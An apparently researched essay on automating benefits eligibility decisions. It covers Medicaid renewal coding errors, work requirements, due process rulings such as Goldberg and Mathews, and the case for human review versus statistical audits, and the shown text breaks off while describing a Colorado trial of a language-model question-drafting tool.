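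1. The state checks each person's eligibility against reliable information it already holds or can obtain from other records.
2. If that is enough, it renews the coverage and sends a notice explaining why. The enrollee doesn't have to reply if the information is correct.
3. If it isn't enough, most enrollees get a partly completed form and at least 30 days to return it. The state may ask only for what it still needs.

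SNAP can't copy the whole process, because its rules require periodic interviews.

The method had a large test after the pandemic. States had kept almost everyone on Medicaid from March 2020 to March 2023, and then had to recheck them all. By the end, 25 million people had lost coverage, about seven in ten of them for procedural reasons. Software had made treatment uniform within each state at most, since how much paperwork a person faced depended heavily on the state. Farrell's *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* reports that in July 2023 Pennsylvania renewed less than 5% of people automatically, while Oregon renewed 86%.

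Luke Farrell was part of a six-person team from the US Digital Service, a federal technology unit. The team went through states' renewal code line by line with state staff and contractors. In one system the code multiplied quarterly income by 12 to get annual income, so someone who earned $4,500 a quarter, or $18,000 a year, would have appeared to earn $54,000. (Australia's Robodebt scheme also went wrong by converting income from one period to another.) Hawaii made its main fix in two weeks, and its automatic renewal rate rose by 15% the next month.

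Farrell and four colleagues later compared four of the states that received help with states that did not. Automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points more in the helped states, all renewals rose by 7.7 points more, and procedural denials fell by 8.3 points. Because total renewals rose only about a third as much as automatic ones, roughly two thirds of the extra automatic renewals probably went to people who would have completed the form anyway, and the rest to people who would otherwise have lost coverage.

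Farrell was evaluating his own team's work, and states starting far behind tend to catch up somewhat without help. But the jumps often came within a month of a specific code change, which is hard to explain by general improvement. The study doesn't show how many of the additional people renewed were eligible.

### The new work requirement

From January 2027, most adults in the Medicaid expansion group must show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, or qualify for an exemption. Supporters of automation think software could spare many of them the paperwork. *Closing the Health Policy Implementation Gap With Artificial Intelligence* (McGinty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for using AI to carry out such policies. Co-author William Schpero suggests linking Medicaid records to payroll and tax data. Co-author Beth McGinty wants people to oversee the AI closely, and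 warns in Weill Cornell's *AI Could Help to Implement Health Policy* against a "hand it over to the bots" solution. The Trump administration, which supports the requirement, makes a similar case for using data. CMS official Dan Brillman said in Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026) that if a state's records show that someone is working, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it".

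Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirements eight months early. Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, explained the method in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). Anyone who earns at least $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, counts as meeting the requirement. The state already has members' income data, so it can check this without writing to them. Together with health records, this confirms about 74% of people. Gonshorowski said staff review every denial several times before it goes out, which is feasible in a small state.

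Even when the automatic rate is high, many of the remaining people can lose coverage. McIntyre and colleagues found that Arkansas and New Hampshire automatically cleared half to two thirds of the people affected by their earlier work requirements. Most of the others lost coverage, or would have if New Hampshire had not suspended its policy. Even if two thirds were cleared, those others would make up more than one in six of all the people affected. KFF Health News reports in *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* that nearly one in four lost coverage in Arkansas within nine months, mostly because of paperwork.

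Nebraska seems to have the same problem. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reported in late November that people there were losing coverage because of paperwork. Since November 13, CMS has let other states wait until July 2027 before dropping anyone over the work requirement, and they have until December 11 to decide whether to wait. Reviewing each denial several times doesn't help much if the reviewers only confirm that a form is missing.

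### Old records

Confirming eligibility from data works only if the data are recent. McIntyre and colleagues give the example of someone whose coverage runs out at the end of June 2027. Most states start checking at least 60 days ahead, so the state may check in April, before employers' wage reports for January to March have arrived. Someone who found a job in January would then seem to be out of work and get a form, while someone who lost a job that month would seem to be employed, and the state could renew their coverage by mistake.

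Employers' wage reports also generally leave out the self-employed, including gig workers. Commercial payroll data are more current, but the best-known database covered only 35% to 40% of workers in 2016. A query can cost as much as $15, more than twice the $6.67 assumed earlier for ten minutes of a reviewer's time, so automation isn't always cheaper. Agencies could also let people share their payroll or bank data directly. In a Louisiana pilot of similar technology, 7% responded.

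### One mistake, many households

The most damaging error after the pandemic was that some states' systems treated a family as one unit when renewing Medicaid. If a family's income is 160% of the federal poverty level, the parents earn too much for Medicaid in most states, where the limit for adults is at or below 133%. The children qualify in every state, because no state sets its limit for them below 170%, and the state's own records are enough to renew their coverage. These systems instead sent the family a form asking about everybody, and ended everybody's coverage if nobody returned it.

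CBS News' *Qualify for Medicaid?* reports that 29 states and the District of Columbia said they had this problem. About 500,000 people got their coverage back, and no single caseworker could have made a mistake affecting that many people.

Defenders of automation can reply that the repair was just as broad. CMS ordered states to test their renewal code, fix it and restore coverage from the day it ended. Defenders can also point to Texas, where automatic renewals were "barely happening at all", according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). Texas had already dropped at least 500,000 children. Some of those children were presumably no longer eligible, but the figure suggests that too little automation can do as much damage as faulty automation.

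The reply is partly right, but restoring coverage doesn't undo a child's missed treatment, and someone has to find the mistake first. Agencies also benefit from testable software only if they run the tests, and the US Digital Service's guide for states, the *Medicaid Renewals Playbook*, notes that nobody had closely examined these systems for many years.

### Rules that need judgement

People who are "medically frail" are exempt from the work requirement, but a diagnosis alone can't prove frailty. KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* explains that the state must also consider whether the condition impairs the person's ability to work. Nebraska's software looks for signs of severity, such as a hospital stay or an order for a wheelchair. That seems a reasonable way to approve clear cases, though it will miss people who are too ill to work but have stayed out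 of hospital.

Claims data can also miss people who have only just fallen ill. A doctor's visit often takes at least about three months to appear in state claims data, and some services take a year. Pradhan (2026), in *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, describes how Eli McCreary of Omaha learned from a hospital that he had lost his Medicaid shortly after a diagnosis of kidney cancer. Delayed data may not have been the cause in his case, but claims data are least complete for people who are newly ill.

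Coglianese and Lai would not automate a decision whose goal nobody can define precisely, and they consider "reasonableness" too vague. They were writing in 2022 about systems that learn to optimise a numerical target. Language models can now apply a standard written in ordinary words, so this condition rules out fewer decisions than it did. Testing is still a problem because, if qualified doctors disagree about whether a patient can work, an agency has no agreed answers to score the software against. *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, a generally favourable account, also accepts that automated government might be less empathic, a concern that accuracy doesn't address.

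### The cost of approving too much

Automatic approval will sometimes renew people who no longer qualify. From October 2029, states will face penalties if erroneous Medicaid spending exceeds 3% of the total. Suppose a state renews 70% of its members automatically and 4% of those renewals are wrong, while staff wrongly renew 1% of the rest. If everyone costs the same, 3.1% of spending is erroneous and the state owes a penalty.

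One response is to demand more proof. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, told KFF Health News that "documentation is critical". But state officials told McIntyre and colleagues that asking for more documents than the law requires can increase the risk of a bad audit, because each extra document gives claimants, caseworkers and computer systems another chance to make a mistake. The Harvard review recommends that states audit their own automatic decisions before the penalties begin.

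According to Stanford Health Policy, the penalty doesn't count eligible people whom a state drops. The planned SNAP charge has the same gap. When a predictive model estimates who is eligible, somebody has to choose the score above which it approves a case. Mello and Nagireddy want states, not their software vendors, to choose that score and to set it to avoid dropping eligible people. But a state worried about the penalty has a reason to set the score higher and send more people a form.

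## The case for a human decision before any refusal or cut

Penalties that count overpayments but ignore wrongful refusals give a state a reason to turn people away. That is one reason legal aid lawyers, civil liberties groups, unions and some legal scholars want a person to decide before an agency refuses or cuts a benefit. They don't generally object to software as such. In *The Automated Administrative State*, the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron (2021) write that agencies can use technology, but should adopt tools only where these strengthen the expertise that justifies giving agencies power.

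### The ACLU's letter to Michigan

On July 30, 2026, the Michigan branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to the state health department about the AI tool that now reads the state's SNAP cases before payment. In the letter, *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the ACLU alleges that AI appears to play "some significant role" in who gets benefits, but that the size of that role is unclear. It argues that the cost-sharing law encourages erring on the side of denial, and it fears more wrong denials in complicated cases and among people with limited English or less education. Federal regulators must approve such machine-learning tools in advance, and the ACLU wants to know whether Michigan got that approval.

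The ACLU asks for 13 sets of records, not a rule that a person must decide every case. The records include test results, known mistakes, and anything showing whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. "We want to understand what evidence they have that it works properly," the ACLU's Phil Mayor said in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*.

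A state spokesperson told States Newsroom in March that staff remain responsible for every decision. Michigan Public's story on the ACLU's letter quotes testimony from the same month and no newer reply. The dispute is therefore over what those staff see and do. Michigan's record with MiDAS gives the ACLU good reason to ask, but the letter doesn't identify any household that lost food assistance because of the new tool.

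### What the form doesn't ask

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) gives an example based on Colorado's benefits software of the time. A 60-year-old woman loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks, and then lives on the streets. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can raise her food assistance. The law would treat her the same way during a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home. The software requires a worker to pick her living situation from a list and enter whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. It classifies her as not homeless, and the worker accepts the result. The woman can't tell whether the worker entered a fact wrongly or the code contained a wrong rule.

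Somebody who talked to her, knew the 90-day rule and could overrule the program would probably have got this right. The worker in Citron's example went along with the software, so the example supports requiring a reviewer with knowledge and authority, not just any human reviewer.

Citron would keep software out of decisions where the law lets people plead circumstances that nobody could list in advance. She has in mind cases like that of the Indiana woman who lost her benefits after missing an interview because she was in hospital with cancer. Better technology could weaken this argument, though. Colorado's program could offer only a fixed list, whereas a language model can generate open questions and follow up on the answers. If those questions become better than a rushed caseworker's, the case for a human decision will need a different basis.

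### Who answers for the decision

Michele Gilman, a law professor whose clinic represents low-income people, told States Newsroom that agency officials must ultimately be accountable: "It can't be 'our vendor screwed up'". An official who has to sign a refusal has a reason to check it first, and the claimant has someone to question. Jennifer Lord, who represented people whom Michigan falsely accused of unemployment fraud, complained that private companies are now "basically writing regulations".

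Colorado's benefits system shows both why a person should decide before any refusal or cut and where that safeguard falls short. Citron found that between 2004 and 2007 programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised, and the state took about two years to fix it. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so workers couldn't check an individual's case for errors.

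A caseworker's name on the notice would have given those patients someone to call. But the caseworker hadn't written the rule and couldn't see it, so it would have been wrong to blame them for the refusal. Accountability here also requires naming the official who approved the code and keeping a record that links the code to the decision.

### *Goldberg v. Kelly*: a hearing before the money stops

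The strongest legal support for this side comes from a case that didn't involve computers. In the late 1960s, New York City residents sued because officials had stopped, or were about to stop, their welfare payments without a prior hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs.

The city responded to the lawsuits with a new procedure. A caseworker with doubts about someone's eligibility had to discuss them with the recipient first. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the recipient got a letter. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could add a written statement. If that official agreed too, payments stopped at once. The recipient could have a full hearing only afterwards, and officials didn't meet the deadlines for these hearings.

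In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. Before a state ends someone's welfare, the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires:

- timely notice with detailed reasons;
- a chance to speak to the decision-maker in person and to question opposing witnesses;
- permission to bring a lawyer, though not at the state's expense;
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original decision, and who explains the outcome.

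Under the city's procedure, up to three officials looked at a case before payments stopped. The Court objected that the recipient could not appear before the official who made the final decision. It considered letters inadequate because many recipients couldn't write well enough to argue their case, and because they couldn't adjust a written statement to what the decision-maker seemed to care about. The caseworker couldn't speak for the recipient either, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them. An official who confirms a software-generated cut without hearing from the recipient would fall short for the same reason.

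The Court was mainly concerned that someone who is in fact eligible may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that searching for food and rent money makes it harder to challenge the decision. The ruling covers people who already receive benefits. It doesn't settle what a state owes first-time applicants, who may be in equal need.

On the ruling's 40th anniversary, the legal aid group NCLEJ said the ruling was good law and that the group still relied on it, but noted that many courts had become less sympathetic. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), a civil liberties report, describes how benefit recipients now also make due process claims against algorithms.

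### Dignity without better accuracy

The Court mostly defended hearings as a way to avoid mistakes. Some supporters of hearings go further and think a person facing the loss of subsistence income should be able to put their case to someone who can understand and respond, even if software would reach the right answer more often. Frank Pasquale argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off by a utilitarian calculation.

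A hungry claimant might prefer a correct answer today to a sympathetic hearing in six weeks, and agencies could let people choose. But Pasquale's word "induced" matters here, because an agency that has let the wait for a human grow to six weeks isn't offering much of a choice. The dignity argument seems strongest when software is about to take something away, since it is hard to see how an automatic approval offends anyone's dignity.

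### Which mistakes deserve the safeguard

The earlier example supports that difference between approvals and refusals without relying on dignity. Once hardship, delay and reviewers' own mistakes were counted, ten minutes of review was worthwhile for refusals if more than 2.1% were wrong, but for approvals only if more than 7.6% were. The Court in *Goldberg* reached a similar judgement without calculating thresholds. It accepted that states would pay some ineligible people while they waited for hearings, and would probably never recover the money, but it gave more weight to the eligible recipient's need.

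Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, thought the Constitution did not require the government to keep paying people it believed it owed nothing, including some who had deliberately cheated. Continuing these payments does cost the government money, and the cost grows the longer people wait for a hearing.

Citron argues that correcting only one kind of error skews a system over time. With the US "No Fly" list, if a terrorist gets onto a plane, officials will study the matching software and fix it, but if the software flags a four-year-old, they probably won't. SNAP's planned penalties create a version of this problem. Requiring a person to look at each refusal is one way to reveal the neglected kind of error, provided that the agency records what the person finds.

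### *Mathews v. Eldridge*: when less is enough

Six years after *Goldberg*, the Court ruled that disability insurance benefits could be stopped without a prior hearing. Eldridge, a worker with chronic anxiety and a back condition, had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire, and the state agency got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered, explained why, and invited him to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His payments stopped. He could have had a hearing later, but at the time a decision after a hearing came more than a year after the cut-off.

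In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to two that these procedures were sufficient. Its opinion set out three factors for courts to weigh:

1. What the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to take it away wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

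On the first factor, the majority reasoned that disability insurance doesn't depend on financial need, so a worker who lost it might have savings, family income or welfare to fall back on. On the second, it thought medical reports were easier to judge on paper than the disputes about honesty common in welfare cases. On the third, it expected nearly everyone to ask for a hearing if payments continued until the decision.

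Justice William Brennan's dissent called the first point speculative. Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, had also filed a brief on Eldridge's side, with government figures showing that the median disabled worker's family had only $940 in cash and other liquid assets in 1965. (Unions have jobs to think about too. Citron notes that Florida cut the staff of its benefits department by 43% after automating.)

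### The same test with different numbers

The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Hearing officers reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants took to a hearing. Reversals at any stage amounted to 12.2% of all the agency's decisions to deny benefits. Most of those happened at the first reconsideration, within a couple of months, and the figure was 3.3% without the reversals at that stage.

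Each figure can be used in the earlier formula for the expected saving from a review, p × c × L. The calculation again assumes that the reviewer corrects half of all errors and that a wrongful cut costs $600, or $1,200 if it causes hardship.

| Chance that the decision is wrong | Saving per case, $600 loss | Saving per case, $1,200 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | $10 | $20 |
| 12.2% | $37 | $73 |
| 58.6% | $176 | $352 |

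Forty minutes of a caseworker's time, enough for a phone call, costs about $27. If a formal hearing costs $300, including the benefits that ineligible people receive while they wait, neither safeguard is worth its cost at a 3.3% error rate. At 12.2%, only the phone call is. At 58.6%, a hearing is worth its cost for someone with nothing else to live on but not for someone with other income, which is roughly the distinction between *Goldberg* and *Mathews*. Since the 58.6% rate comes only from people who pursued an appeal, it supports hearings only for those who ask for one.

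None of these figures is an exact error rate. Claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so some reversals corrected decisions that had been reasonable at the time, and the figures omit wrong decisions that nobody appealed. The Court treated them as relevant but not decisive.

Software can change the result of the *Mathews* test in either direction. If it reduced wrongful cuts from 12% to 3%, the test would favour less human review than before. If it made more wrongful cuts, or if agencies used it on people with less to fall back on, the test would favour more.

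Citron argues that courts also misapply the third factor to software. A hearing on one claimant's case might need an expert to work out what the code did. If the expert costs $30,000 and the claimant has $1,200 at stake, a court will refuse the expense. But if the expert finds a faulty rule that would otherwise cost 1,000 people $1,200 each, the total at stake is $1.2 million, and correcting the code for the other 999 costs almost nothing extra. She wants courts to count all the cases the software will decide. This is a good argument, but it supports investigating the code more than it supports having a person look at every refusal.

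### Objections

One objection is that human discretion can be biased. Citron accepts that a prejudiced official tends to harm the same group each time, while coding mistakes are more likely to help some people and hurt others. She proposes software that lists the factors a worker should consider and makes the worker record reasons and the weight given to each. That helps only if someone compares the records, since a biased worker can usually write down an acceptable reason. Limiting the worker's power would also help. If software proposes refusals and a worker can only confirm or overturn them, no claimant ends up worse off than under the software alone, although some groups may still get more leniency than others.

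A second problem is that human review does not guarantee a correct decision. In Citron's examples from Colorado, California and Texas, workers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but the systems still produced vast numbers of wrong ones. She concludes that such arrangements differ little in practice from full automation, because people tend to trust computers. Her evidence is mostly from other fields, so how often reviewers catch mistakes is a question for later evidence. She also asks for a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, training for hearing officers about automation bias, and a written explanation of how far they relied on the computer. Gilman makes a similar complaint about Michigan's unemployment system, where claimants could appeal to a judge. She considers that review meaningless because nobody could explain the system's findings.

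The third objection is that human review takes time. Michigan refused 259,311 SNAP applications in 2025, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *State denied nearly 260,000 SNAP applications in Michigan last year* (2026). Reviewing each refusal for ten minutes would take about 43,000 hours, the work of 24 full-time staff, and cost $1.7 million at $40 an hour. Forty minutes each, with a phone call, would take 96 staff and cost $6.9 million. Reviewing cuts to existing benefits would add to that. These sums are small next to the $304 million a year that Michigan could owe under the cost-sharing law. But if the agency takes those 96 people away from processing applications, eligible households will wait longer for their first payment. The majority in *Mathews* warned that the cost of protecting the undeserving may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

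Supporters can answer that the time for reviewing refusals should come from approvals, where software can do more of the work at less risk. If an agency approves 700 of every 1,000 applications and refuses 300, spending 40 minutes reviewing each refusal takes 200 hours. Software would have to save about 17 minutes per approval to free up that time, or just over four minutes if each review took ten.

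## The case for auditing the system rather than relying on reviewers

Giving caseworkers more time to check refusals helps claimants only if the caseworkers find the mistakes. Some scholars who study how people work with software doubt that they will, as do some in an older field that studies agencies deciding huge numbers of cases. Both groups would have the agency measure how often its decisions are wrong and fix the causes, instead of relying on a person to catch each error.

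### Why requiring a reviewer can backfire

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

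Green objects to all three approaches. An agency can satisfy the first by having someone click through the software's decisions. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and in most of the research Green reviews, people overrode software in the wrong cases. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful".

Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff. They then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making the predictions themselves. This seems worse for a risk score than for an AI flag. A reviewer can check a flag against a pay stub, but can't look up whether a case that scored 30% should have scored 10%. Green's examples are mostly predictive tools, so the argument applies less directly to software that points to its evidence.

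Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a doubtful tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is only worth using if it improves sentences, and it can't do that without changing some of them. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to show to a judge at all.

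The reviewer is also convenient to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation, not the technology, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold the chief and the vendors responsible, because they chose to use the system.

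People who want a human decision before every refusal see a named caseworker as someone who must answer for the outcome, but Green expects the caseworker to take the blame for a tool that somebody else bought. Michigan's assurance that its specialists remain responsible for SNAP decisions is consistent with either view.

Lawmakers notice that an algorithm lacks something people have, such as judgement, and add a person to supply it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person working with a machine may do worse than you would expect from either list, so Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the combination, starting with what the person is for. For example, a reviewer who is there to correct errors needs time and the original documents,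 while one who is there so that claimants can talk to a human being must, above all, be reachable by phone.

### Proof before adoption

Green doesn't want agencies to remove people and let the software run alone. The proposal is that an agency must justify a tool in writing before using it for important decisions. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the agency would ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the tool has performed in rigorous, public tests:

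- If the decision needs little judgement and the tool has tested well, software can do most of the work. Too much human involvement could even make the results worse.
- If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the tool has tested badly, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the tool comes in only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

On this test, processing a complete SNAP report that shows no change is a good candidate for automation, but judging whether someone is too ill to work is not, at least until trials with caseworkers show that a tool helps.

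Those trials would test people and software together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would track when staff override the tool, for instance to check for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's case before adoption. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

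One weakness is that only the new tool has to be tested, while the rushed caseworkers it would assist do not. Suppose a state refuses 100,000 applications a year and a tool would cut wrongful refusals from 10% to 5%. Each year spent on approval then leaves 5,000 more eligible households without benefits. On the other hand, a trial of MiDAS on a few hundred old claims would probably have revealed an error rate anywhere near 93% before Michigan accused anyone. There is therefore a strong case for a quick test, but a weaker one for a long approval process.

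### Due process as management

The older argument began as a response to *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Simon observes in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration* that the ruling built fairness around claims that individuals bring for themselves, separate from the agency's ordinary operations. This approach does little for people who never bring a claim. From 1974, the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that due process also has a "management side", meaning that an agency owes people a well-designed system that it monitors and keeps improving. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) applied this idea to Social Security disability claims.

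Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, estimated what greater accuracy in disability claims might be worth. The average claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide. Preventing an error in one more claim out of every 100 would gain an average of $300 per claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on administration.

Mashaw then qualified this, because some errors matter more than others. Refusing a gravely ill person is a terrible mistake. For a 55-year-old with high blood pressure and a bad back who is close to the legal threshold, either decision may be defensible, and proving one wrong is expensive. He concluded that quality reviewers could reasonably concentrate on clear errors. That is a sensible way to spend an audit budget, though a claimant near the threshold may need the money just as badly.

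Mashaw also recognized that management could go too far. Requiring every judge to approve between 30% and 40% of claims each month would nearly eliminate the differences in approval rates between judges, but it would also make claimants compete for a benefit that the law promises to everyone who qualifies.

### What happened at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best test of this approach comes from the board that hears veterans' appeals, mostly about disability compensation. For nearly 15 years, the board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for a team of full-time attorneys to check. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

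*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared nearly 600,000 cases and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Decisions were selected for checking at random, so the checked and unchecked ones should have been alike in every other way, and fewer successful appeals against the checked ones would have shown that the programme worked.

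The board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. This doesn't by itself disprove the board's figure, since veterans mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. If they appealed eight in every 100 decisions and the court returned six, the other 94 could still be right.

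Comparing the reviewers with the court on the same decisions is more damaging. Daniel Ho and David Marcus, two of the researchers, write in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the reviewers found defective reasoning one sixth as often as the court did. But a defective decision isn't always a wrongful denial. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that about three quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations, so some of those veterans will have been denied again with a better explanation.

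The researchers think the programme failed because it had two conflicting jobs. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered the accuracy rate the board showed to Congress, so the board had a reason to count leniently. The reported rate was 94% in 2018, when the board decided 62% more cases than the year before. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed."

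These results are equally awkward for supporters of human review and of internal quality assurance, because skilled lawyers in a quality assurance programme checked decisions before they took effect and made no measurable difference. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2020), in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, conclude that neither courts nor managers can fix mass decision-making alone. They call for outside intervention, oversight by the people affected, and better management within the agency.

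### What an audit would contain

An audit that learned from the board's mistakes would work roughly like this:

1. The auditor draws separate random samples of approvals and refusals, including cases that no member of staff looked at and refusals for missing paperwork.
2. Someone independent decides each case again from the original documents, without seeing the software's output or the first decision, and contacts the claimant if facts are missing.
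3. The auditor publishes error rates by type of error and by group, such as disabled people or those with limited English.
4. The agency corrects the errors and looks for other people affected by the same fault.
5. If the error rate passes a limit set in advance, the agency switches the tool off.

The sample can be surprisingly small. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

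n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

For a 5% error rate and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 refusals. This number hardly depends on how many refusals a state issues. Michigan, with 259,311 SNAP refusals in 2025, would need almost the full 1,825, and a state with 10,000 would need about 1,540. More demanding questions need larger samples.

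| What the auditor wants to estimate | Refusals to decide again |
|---|---|
| A 5% error rate, to within one point | 1,825 |
| A 17% error rate, to within one point | 5,421 |
| A 5% error rate, to within half a point | 7,300 |
| A 5% error rate in each of four groups, to within one point | 7,300 |

Even if each case took three hours, with a fresh interview, 1,825 cases would cost about $219,000 at $40 an hour. A forty-minute review of every Michigan refusal would cost $6.9 million.

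The switch-off limit is harder to design. A sample of 1,825 cases a year is about 150 a month. Suppose the agency stops using the tool if more than 8% of a month's sample is wrong. A tool with a steady 5% error rate would have a 38% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in a year through bad luck alone. A tool with a 10% error rate would pass in about one month out of four. Pooling three months of results makes both mistakes much rarer, but a bad tool could then run longer before the agency stopped it.

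### The household refused today

If 5% of Michigan's refusals were wrong, about 13,000 households would have lost benefits they were owed. An audit of 1,825 refusals would find about 91 of those households. It would give an accurate statewide error rate but would not directly help the other households.

Supporters of audits can reply that one finding may help many people. Correcting the Medicaid fault that treated families as one unit restored coverage to about 500,000 people. A random audit would probably have found that fault early, because it affected so many families. Rare faults are harder to find this way. A fault that caused one in 1,000 refusals would appear about twice, on average, in a sample of 1,825, with a 16% chance of not appearing at all. Agencies would still need complaints, appeals and direct tests of the code.

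An audit also doesn't have to replace individual hearings. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) restates Mashaw's idea and focuses on courts that handle debts, evictions and child support, where most defendants have no lawyer. It proposes keeping the hearing, having judges draw out the facts themselves, and making courts responsible for monitoring and reducing errors across all their cases.

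Audits could also show whether human review is worth the money. An agency could send a random half of its proposed refusals to a reviewer, then have an independent auditor re-decide 1,000 cases from each half. That sample would be large enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%. If review made no difference, the agency could move the reviewers to more useful work.

### Measuring the wrong thing

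SNAP's payment error rate shows that an audit can be statistically careful and still reward a state for losing eligible households. According to Curda, reviewers at the veterans' board looked only for errors the board considered "undebatable". That resembles Mashaw's advice to concentrate on clear errors, but the board then published the result as its accuracy rate.

An auditor who reads only the file will also approve many refusals for missed interviews. Contacting households helps, but some won't answer. If 5% of refusals are wrong among the 70% of households that the auditor reaches, and 15% among the rest, the true error rate is 8%. An agency that reported 5% would omit more than a third of its wrongful refusals.

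The remedy is to compare the audit with something the agency doesn't control. Court outcomes provided that comparison for the veterans' board, but the problem came to light only because outside researchers obtained the data.

### Audits that change nothing

An agency can also measure the right thing and ignore the result. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) found that the Department of Veterans Affairs didn't systematically assess whether its staff and judges decided similar cases consistently. Curda found the same gap at the board 21 years later. The board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined, and it didn't check whether judges corrected the errors reviewers found.

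Outside pressure changed some of this. The recommendations page for GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) records that in December 2024 the board adopted written procedures for calculating its accuracy rate and began asking judges whether they would correct each error. But the board still refuses to study consistency. It argues that judges must be independent and shouldn't be forced to agree. GAO replies that studying the differences doesn't force anyone to agree and could show where judges need training.

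Staff also need an incentive to get decisions right. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that employees face more pressure to be fast than to be accurate. The planned SNAP charge suggests that agencies take audits seriously when they stand to lose a lot of money, but they are charged nothing for wrongful refusals.

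## How accurate staff and software are, apart and together

An agency can use an audit to find out how often its decisions are wrong. To know whether software would help, it also has to compare staff working alone, software working alone, and staff using the software, all on the same kind of case. Most of the figures that officials and critics quote cover only one of the three.

The staff error rate is easy to misstate. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the most careful trial of AI in this field, yet even they write, in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. That figure is roughly the case and procedural error rate. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. Software that got 25% of refusals wrong would seem more accurate than staff if compared with the 44% figure, but less accurate if compared with the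 17%.

### The Colorado trial

When someone in Colorado quits a job and claims unemployment benefits, an adjudicator often has to write to the worker or the former employer to find out why. Many adjudicators copy and adapt questions from their own spreadsheets. Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to build a tool that helps adjudicators write these questions but doesn't decide claims. One language model reads the claim and the employer's reply and suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics or types an instruction, a second model drafts questions, and the adjudicator edits them.

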